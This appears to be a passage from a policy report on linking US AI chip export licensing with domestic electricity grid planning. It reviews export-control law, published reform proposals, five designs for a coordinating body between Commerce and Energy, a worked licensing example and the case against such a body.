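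Because few companies export AI chips, BIS could get most of the figures it needed from Nvidia and a few others. Officials could then estimate the combined effect of all chip exports every few months and use the result for individual licences. The gas process already works roughly this way, with one national study used for every application. But an LNG permit lets the exporter sell to almost any country that is not under sanctions, whereas BIS would still have to check each chip buyer for security risks.

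Confidentiality is a harder problem, because few people outside BIS could correct a bad estimate for a chip licence. Gas companies, industrial users and environmental groups could all use public records to challenge the LNG study.

### Short-supply controls and the 2018 law

The U.S. *Export Administration Act of 1979* gave three grounds for controlling exports: national security, foreign policy and short supply. The third allowed restrictions to stop an "excessive drain of scarce materials" from harming the American economy, or to curb serious inflation caused by foreign demand. The president could limit exports of any goods on this ground and charge exporters a licence fee.

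The 1979 Act also required the Commerce Department to monitor exports that might cause a serious shortage or price rise. Companies' data stayed confidential, but Commerce had to publish weekly or monthly totals of actual and expected exports, along with figures on prices, supply and demand. A similar report on chip exports would give grid planners much of the information they lack without revealing any company's orders.

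Commerce also had to consult the Energy Secretary before deciding whether to monitor or restrict exports of energy equipment, such as drilling rigs and gas liquefaction plants. The provision excluded nuclear energy, which now dominates the Energy Department's licence reviews.

Congress set a much stricter test for exporting crude oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline than for exporting natural gas, where exporters benefit from a presumption in their favour. Alaskan oil exports were banned unless the president found that they would not reduce the US petroleum supply and would lower refiners' costs within three months, with consumers getting at least 75% of the savings. Congress then had to approve.

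The 1979 Act expired in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to maintain its licensing system until Congress replaced the Act in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. The repealed provisions included section 4606, "Short supply controls", of the U.S. Code's *Export Administration*. The regulations still listed short supply as a reason for controls in 2020, but a regulation alone cannot restore a power Congress has removed from the statute.

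The law that the Bureau of Industry and Security now applies, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, keeps the first two grounds of the 1979 Act almost word for word and leaves out the third. Officials may use their powers only to further the policy aims that the Act lists. Four parts of it come closest to a domestic energy test:

- Officials must fully consider the effect on the US economy before they use export controls. They could include electricity in this, but the requirement limits the use of controls and does not create a new reason for them.
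- The Act treats American technological leadership as part of national security. BIS could argue that exporting scarce chips would weaken American AI developers. But the same passage says that leadership depends on American companies competing abroad, which is an argument for exporting.
- The test of harm to the defence industrial base might cover a shortage of computing for military suppliers, but not higher household electricity bills.
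- Controls can help prevent attacks on critical infrastructure such as the power grid. This concerns how a buyer might use an exported item, and says nothing about how much electricity Americans have.

None of these lets BIS refuse a licence only because of domestic electricity supply. BIS has more freedom when an export already needs a licence for security reasons. For example, it could try adding a question about powered sites to the supply certifications in its 2026 H200 rule. It would have to link the answer to a security aim, such as keeping enough training capacity in the United States. That argument is plausible for sales to China but weak for sales to Norway.

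The 2018 Act also bans fees for export licences, so BIS could not charge chip exporters a licence fee to help pay for power lines. The government takes its share of H200 sales to China through a tariff instead.

Sharing information would be easier than refusing licences. The Act calls for national security and foreign policy agencies to have ready access to export control information. That access should cover the Energy Department, at least for its security work, but probably not utilities or grid operators such as PJM. BIS might still be able to give them totals that don't identify individual companies.

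Bringing back the 1979 wording would solve only part of the problem because it dealt with shortages of the goods being exported. It might have covered chips when American buyers could not get enough of them, but not a shortage of electricity, which exporting chips does not make worse. If Congress wanted BIS to weigh both, it would have to list training capacity and power supply separately in the new law and specify what officials should do when an export helps one and harms the other.

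## Design options for a coordinating body

Even if Congress listed training capacity and power supply in the export control law, some official would still have to weigh one against the other. A coordinating body would do that job. It could be any committee, council or office that brings export licensing and energy planning into one decision process. The United States has no such body, and there appears to be no published plan for one, but several authors have proposed reforms that would supply parts of such a body.

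### Published proposals

Most reformers want to combine the tools Washington uses against rival economies, such as sanctions and export controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls for a single agency in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The agency would contain BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office, and the State and Defense units that work on export controls. Its main task would be to stop China and Russia from evading the rules. The commission doesn't name the Energy Department as a member, but it allows for "other appropriate organizations".

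Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a single export licensing agency in 2010, but the Obama administration never turned the idea into a specific plan, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Dezenski and Birenbaum (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, propose an "Economic Pentagon" in *A Gameplan for American Economic Security* and offer several ways to build it. One is an Economic Security Council alongside the National Security Council. Another is a command centre modelled on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with members from Defense, Commerce, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Agriculture and the intelligence agencies, but not from Energy.

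Other plans put the work inside an existing department. A Council on Foreign Relations task force recommends an Economic Security Center at Commerce. Representative Young Kim's 2025 bill would put one State Department under secretary in charge of trade, energy, technology and sanctions, according to congress.wiki. That official would cover both technology and energy, but mainly as a diplomat, with no part in planning American power lines.

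Other proposals focus on construction. In its response to the government's 2025 request for ideas on AI policy, IFP proposed an "AI Infrastructure Czar" and "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. It covered export controls in a separate chapter.

Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, come closest to linking chips with electricity supply. They want the United States and its allies to finance data centres and power plants together in other countries, and argue that computing abroad can offset the slow growth of American generation. But their plan concerns export finance and does not cover power plants in the United States.

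None of these proposals would link chip licensing to American grid planning. They mostly address either smuggling or slow construction, and neither problem requires an official to look at both a licence application and a load forecast.

### Five designs

The designs below run from a small change in practice to a full reorganisation. Staff numbers and reporting intervals are illustrative.

| Design | Members | Legal basis | Information | Powers | Deadlines | Appeal |
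|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing duty | BIS and the Energy Department's grid staff | Existing law for single cases; a new Act for a firm duty | Chips licensed and shipped, by model and country; powered sites, by region | None over licences | Monthly, and within nine days for very large applications | None needed for licences; companies can object to releases that identify them |
| Wider Energy mandate | The four departments that review licences now | Executive order and Commerce rule; an Act for refusals on energy grounds | The application plus a grid estimate | Energy can recommend conditions or denial, and has one vote in four | 30 days to recommend, 90 in all | The existing committees, then the President |
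| White House council | Commerce, Energy, State, Defense and Treasury, with about 15 staff | Executive order | Whatever the departments supply | Advice to the President | The President sets them | Informal, to the President |
| Statutory joint council | Commerce and Energy secretaries as co-chairs, State and Defense; FERC's chair and a state regulator without votes | New Act | Reports that chip sellers, cloud companies and utilities must file | Publishes an outlook; gives opinions that Commerce must answer | Outlook twice a year; opinions within 30 days | The existing committees for the licence itself |
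| Merged department | One secretary over BIS and the Energy Department's grid offices | New Act | Both sets of files | Decides licences and federal grid funding | 90 days | State and Defense can appeal to the President |

### A duty to share data

Current law already allows much of this design. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act, keeps licence applications and decisions from the public unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. But it lets BIS share them "on a case-by-case basis" with departments that do not enforce export controls. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that the earlier law's secrecy clause was aimed at disclosure to the public, not to other federal agencies.

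However, a monthly file on every chip licence may not count as "case-by-case". Commerce could approve each month's file separately, but a secretary who disliked the arrangement could stop approving them, and only Congress can make the arrangement a lasting duty.

The file would have to cover shipments as well as licences. In November 2026 a House committee released BIS records of approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all the chips were H200s, they would need about 1.2 GW. But the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia's licensed sales, as later reported for its third quarter, would equal only about 89,000 H200s, so a planner who counted approvals would have overestimated the load about tenfold.

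Licence records also miss chips that need no licence. American cloud companies can send chips to their own sites in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. In July 2026 Commerce opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips without a licence (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). BIS would therefore need to add exporters' reports and customs declarations to the licence records. The declarations may be harder to share because exporters file them through a system that the Census Bureau helps run, and the Act leaves the bureau's data under separate confidentiality rules.

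In return, the Energy Department would give BIS a list of American sites that have power but no chips. It would have to compile the list by combining utilities' data on power with cloud companies' data on chips. The department's statistics arm, the Energy Information Administration, could survey both, since it can require companies to answer.

Two bills in Congress would help in small ways. Representative Jason Crow's bill would modernise BIS's computer systems through 2030, partly so that it can share data safely with partners, according to congress.wiki (2025). A bill from senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim would create technical committees whose members sign non-disclosure agreements, ExecutiveGov reports. A few planners from PJM and other grid operators could see licence data under the same kind of agreement.

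But if such a planner at PJM removed an Ohio campus from the forecast after learning from a confidential file that it had lost its chips, the local utility would certainly ask why, and the planner could not explain.

### A wider mandate for the Energy Department

The Energy Department could bring grid specialists to licence meetings without any new law. NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology already attend the Operating Committee on some cases without voting, according to Mi-Yong Kim's account for Bass, Berry & Sims. Allowing objections to a licence on electricity grounds would still require changes to Executive Order 12981 and Commerce's regulations. Refusing a licence outright on those grounds would probably also require a change to the law.

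One successful objection could affect many later cases. Kim explains that the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, the first level of appeal, also gives guidance on how officials should treat similar applications. If the committee agreed even once to hold back chips for an American site that was ready to run them, lower-level officials would have a precedent to follow.

The department might not apply a wider mandate strictly. It already decides who may export electricity, and the Federal Power Act requires it to refuse if an export would impair the sufficiency of supply in the United States. In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen complained that the department's new rule on these exports contradicted its own findings of an energy emergency (Howland, 2026, *DOE’s new power export rule at odds with ‘energy emergency’ findings*). The group argued that exported power is necessarily unavailable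 to customers at home. A department that faces this complaint about electricity may also be lenient about chips, because exporting them frees power at home.

A seat on the committee also has little value if Commerce controls the agenda. Representative Ann Wagner introduced a bill in 2026 that would let other agencies force a vote on adding companies to the Entity List, according to Inside Trade's *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS* (2026). If the Energy Department's mandate were widened, the department would need a similar right to put a large licence application before the committee.

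### A White House council

A president could set up a council by executive order within weeks. Its 15 staff might include chip supply analysts, grid engineers and a few licensing lawyers, mostly on loan from departments. The council would have no legal power over licences, but a call from the White House can influence a decision more than a formal vote. The Treasury and National Security Council staff wrote the November 2026 rule without such a council.

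An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) proposed a White House office for national and economic security on the grounds that the State Department takes months over decisions that need to be made in minutes. The law firm Proskauer argues that technology rules at Commerce and Justice need sustained coordination that only a working National Security Council can provide.

That coordination depends heavily on the President's interest. In May 2025, President Trump and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shrank the National Security Council and moved many of its powers to the State and Defense departments, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Eighteen months later, the council's staff were directing chip policy. A utility planning a ten-year power line project could not rely on a council whose influence changes this quickly, or whose founding order a later President might revoke.

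### A joint council with a published outlook

This council's main product would be a chip and power outlook, published twice a year. For each half of the next two years, it would estimate how many chips American buyers could get after exports and how many megawatts of powered sites would be ready for them in each grid region. Officials could compare the two to estimate how many chips the country could export without reducing its own computing capacity.

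Suppose the outlook expects three million GB300-class chips and 5 GW of newly powered sites. At 2.12 kW a chip, the sites can run

5,000,000 kW ÷ 2.12 kW ≈ 2.36 million chips,

so about 640,000 are spare. At the higher estimate of 3.4 kW, the sites can run only 1.47 million, and about 1.5 million are spare. The outlook would have to publish the whole range, and it would be most useful when exports were clearly below or above it.

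The council would also need several scenarios for export policy. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described two directions for American controls, making deals with China or enforcing the controls strictly, but considered a middle path more likely. The council could estimate chip supply under all three, so that utilities could see how much of their expected demand depended on which policy was adopted.

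Publishing totals has precedents. In the dispute behind the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), Commerce released combined licence data for several countries but withheld the details of individual applications. In July 2025 Congress passed a bill requiring an annual report to Congress on licence applications for arms-embargoed countries and blacklisted companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *US President Set to Sign Export Control Transparency Act into Law*. That report will generally exclude applications to export chips to the Gulf or South-East Asia.

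Published figures on AI chip exports could reveal individual companies' orders, because there are few sellers and many large orders. If Malaysia has one big applicant in a given half-year, a figure for Malaysia reveals that company's order. To reduce this risk, the council could combine countries into regions, round to the nearest half a gigawatt and wait three months before publishing. Each step makes the outlook less useful to planners, but a utility in Ohio cares more about how many chips are left for the United States than about where the others went.

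Outsiders could test the outlook in two ways. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can see confidential licence files and could check the outlook's totals against them. Consumer advocates could challenge the outlook in state rate cases, where utilities have to defend the forecasts behind their spending.

An applicant who lost a licence would have less protection, because section 4821 of the same law exempts licensing from the ordinary procedures for challenging agency decisions in court. The Act creating the council should therefore require the council to give its opinion in writing and let the applicant respond before Commerce decides.

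### A merged department

One secretary in charge of both export licensing and federal grid policy could settle disagreements quickly, but combining those responsibilities would take years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects the narrower merger it proposes to be a "multi-year process", and wants Congress to strengthen BIS in the meantime because enforcement cannot wait.

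Dezenski helped set up the Department of Homeland Security after the September 2001 attacks. She and Birenbaum now describe the department as a possible template for a new economic security agency, but also as "a cautionary tale" about how little consolidation can do alone. The merged ministries of Japan and pre-2025 South Korea provide no evidence that consolidation alone can do more.

Merging the departments could hide the conflict it was meant to settle. When separate departments disagree about a licence, each must give reasons, which leaves a record of the dispute. In a merged department, a secretary who had promised chips to a foreign government could ignore the grid staff's estimate, and Congress might never hear about it.

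### One application, five bodies

Suppose a chip seller applies on 1 March 2027 to send 200,000 GB300s to a Malaysian-owned campus in Johor. The chips would need 424 MW at the lower estimate of facility power. The seller cannot make more that year, and two American companies also want the chips. One has a campus in Ohio, where PJM is short of power and cannot connect it until late 2028. The other has an empty data hall in Texas with 150 MW ready.

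The Texas hall can run

150,000 kW ÷ 2.12 kW ≈ 71,000 chips.

If the seller kept all 200,000 chips in the United States, 71,000 could run and the other 129,000 would wait in storage for the Ohio connection. The export therefore leaves the country with 71,000 fewer running chips. An official who cared about training capacity might release 129,000 at once and reserve the rest for American buyers with power. At 3.4 kW a chip, however, the hall can run only 44,000, so even in this simple case officials could disagree widely about how many to release.

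Under the existing procedure, Commerce would refer the application to other departments by 10 March and receive their recommendations by 9 April. Any appeal to the President would reach him by 30 May. The Energy Department's reviewers would check the buyer for links to nuclear weapons. PJM would hear about the Ohio campus only if the developer had changed its request, and not until September, when utilities next submit changes to their forecasts.

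| Body | What it knows, and when | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing duty | By 10 March, Energy's grid staff know the size of the order and BIS knows about the empty hall | Nothing in the licence; national totals reach PJM in April, five months before the utilities' submissions |
| Wider Energy mandate | The same facts, with a formal estimate by 9 April | Energy can recommend reserving 71,000 chips, but needs two allies to overturn an approval |
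| White House council | Possibly before 1 March, if the two governments have discussed the deal | The President can press Commerce to approve, split or delay the order |
| Statutory joint council | January's outlook already shows spare power in Texas and a shortage in PJM; its opinion is ready by 9 April | Commerce must accept the council's advice or explain in writing why not |
| Merged department | Both files on 1 March, if its offices compare them | The secretary can split the order and offer federal money for grid upgrades |

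The Ohio campus stays unconnected in every row, because refusing the licence would not get a power line built. Approving it would not free any electricity in Ohio either, since the campus was not yet using any. The PJM shortage matters to the decision only because it shows which American buyers could not use the chips.

One advantage of the joint council is that it can influence where chips are sold without relying on the licence. If the January outlook shows spare power in Texas, the seller has a reason to look for customers there before it signs a contract with Malaysia, and the company with the empty hall may already have its chips by March.

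Reserving chips would be the hardest step legally. Reserving them ahead of a Malaysian buyer would go further than the failed GAIN AI Act, which covered only sales to arms-embargoed countries. Without a new law, BIS would have to argue that 71,000 chips for a single commercial data centre in Texas matter to national security, which would be difficult.

### FERC, the states, lobbying and delay

FERC is formally part of the Energy Department, but the law that created the department bars the Energy Secretary from directing FERC's commissioners. A merged department would not change that unless Congress also ended FERC's independence. FERC's chair could sit on a council as a nonvoting member and explain how grid connection rules work, but rules against private communication would limit what the chair could discuss about contested cases such as PJM's large-load tariff.

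A council could ask the Energy Secretary to send FERC another proposal, but FERC might respond slowly. Secretary Wright sent the last proposal at least 360 days ago, long enough to complete the 90-day chip licence procedure four times, and FERC has still not decided on the grid operators' plans.

A coordinating body would have less power over state commissions. The federal government cannot order them to carry out its programmes, but it can require them to consider a federal policy. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 made state regulators consider certain federal standards but left them free to reject those standards, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A new Act could require commissions to consider the chip and power outlook in the same way. An Ohio commission would have to consider the outlook before approving a new substation, but could still decide that local customers should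 not bear the risk.

Chip sellers and utilities would lobby a council to believe different things. A seller benefits if officials think American grids can't power more chips, because exports then seem harmless. A utility that earns a return on new plants benefits if officials expect many chips to stay in the country. A cloud company short of chips might exaggerate how much data center space it has with power available. The council could partly check each claim against the others, so it should collect all three and publish how it chose between them. A White House council would be the easiest to capture, since it could meet privately with one company and leave no public record.

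Exporters are right to worry about delay. The section of the U.S. Code after *§ 4814. Administration of export controls* states Congress's view that officials should generally decide licences within 30 days, but chip licences already take much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the Johor campus were finished and waiting for chips, each extra month of review could cost its owner about $850 million in revenue.

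No design should add a stage to the licensing procedure. The Department of Energy or a council could give its opinion within the existing 30-day review, and silence should count as no objection, as it does now for departments that miss the deadline. A size threshold would spare grid staff from reviewing most applications. FERC's suggested 50 MW threshold for large loads would be a sensible starting point.

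### The case against any such body

Export controls work best when companies and allies believe they are about security. In a CSIS commentary, Howell complains that Washington has already used them to raise revenue, steer industry and bargain in trade talks, and that the controls have led China to pursue self-sufficiency faster. An electricity test would add another purpose. It would also weaken the American position in trade law, which generally forbids export limits but makes an exception for security. Japan or the Netherlands might agree to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to slow a military rival, but they have no reason to do so to keep American data centres supplied with chips.

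The market may also solve the problem without a coordinating body. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the owner of the empty 150 MW hall in the example forgoes about $300 million a month, which is a strong reason to outbid the buyer in Johor. If the owner doesn't, the Johor buyer may have a better use for the chips. Officials would struggle to improve on the market's allocation, especially when the main shortage can shift from power to chips within about a year, as CNAS thinks it did between 2025 and 2026.

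The stakes for the grid are small. The whole H200 allowance for China would need less than 4% as much power as the data centre growth that PJM alone forecasts. An official with a year to improve load forecasts should probably start with duplicate requests for power.

Much of this criticism is right, but it applies to some designs more than others. Howell's objection to officials directing private companies, for example, does not apply to a data-sharing duty, which would not give officials that power.

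BIS already has aims beyond security, contrary to what the objection assumes. In its budget request to Congress, BIS (2025) includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" in its core mission. Under its H200 rule, it already assesses domestic chip supply, but without knowing whether the buyers have the electricity to run the chips.

The case for letting the market allocate chips is weaker when a buyer is a government or is backed by one, since it may pay for influence or prestige as well as revenue. Sellers short of stock may also favour their largest customers over the highest bidder. These are reasons to monitor the market, but they do not show that a committee would allocate chips better.

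On balance, the objection is strong enough to reject the proposal to let any department refuse a licence on energy grounds, because the benefit is too small and uncertain to justify weakening controls whose main purpose is security. It does not rule out sharing data or publishing an outlook, which would take few resources and would not change who makes licensing decisions.

### Which design suits which country

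For a country that exports chips, the best choice is a data-sharing duty followed by a statutory outlook. The United States already holds the licence files, and its main difficulty is getting usable totals to hundreds of utilities and 50 state commissions without exposing companies' orders. BIS and the Energy Department could begin sharing data case by case under existing law, at the cost of a few salaries, and find out within a year whether grid planners use it. If planners do, Congress could create the joint council and give it a permanent right to the information.

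The council should give opinions only on the largest applications, and the four departments should keep their current votes. A merged department would take years to create and still leave FERC and the states outside it. A White House council could help negotiate a deal like the Emirati one, where the same talks cover chips, foreign investment and American power supply, but it should not be the only body that keeps the figures.

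An importing country has no licence files to share, because the US government makes the decisions about its chip access. Its developers know which chips they have ordered and its diplomats know how the talks are going, but its utility may know neither. A small council close to the head of government suits an importing country better, since chip access comes in a few large decisions and the same people may have to negotiate with the US government and tell the utility what to build.

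Such a council would need members from the trade ministry, the energy ministry, the main utility and the office that handles talks with Washington. Malaysia's data centre task force already includes both ministries. Britain would need a closed group of officials, separate from its AI Energy Council. The design also suits countries such as Japan and South Korea, which export chipmaking equipment or memory but import most of their AI chips.

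The council could get its information from grid connection applications. A developer asking for more than 50 MW would state how many chips it has ordered, whether they need an American export licence, and, if so, when it applied for one. The utility could then release power in stages. A 300 MW campus in Johor might get its first 100 MW straight away and the rest when BIS approves the chips. The developer could appeal to the energy regulator if the utility gave its place in the queue to someone else. Power plants take too long to build for the utility to wait for licence decisions before starting, so the council would still have to tell it how many of the pending licences it expected Washington to grant.
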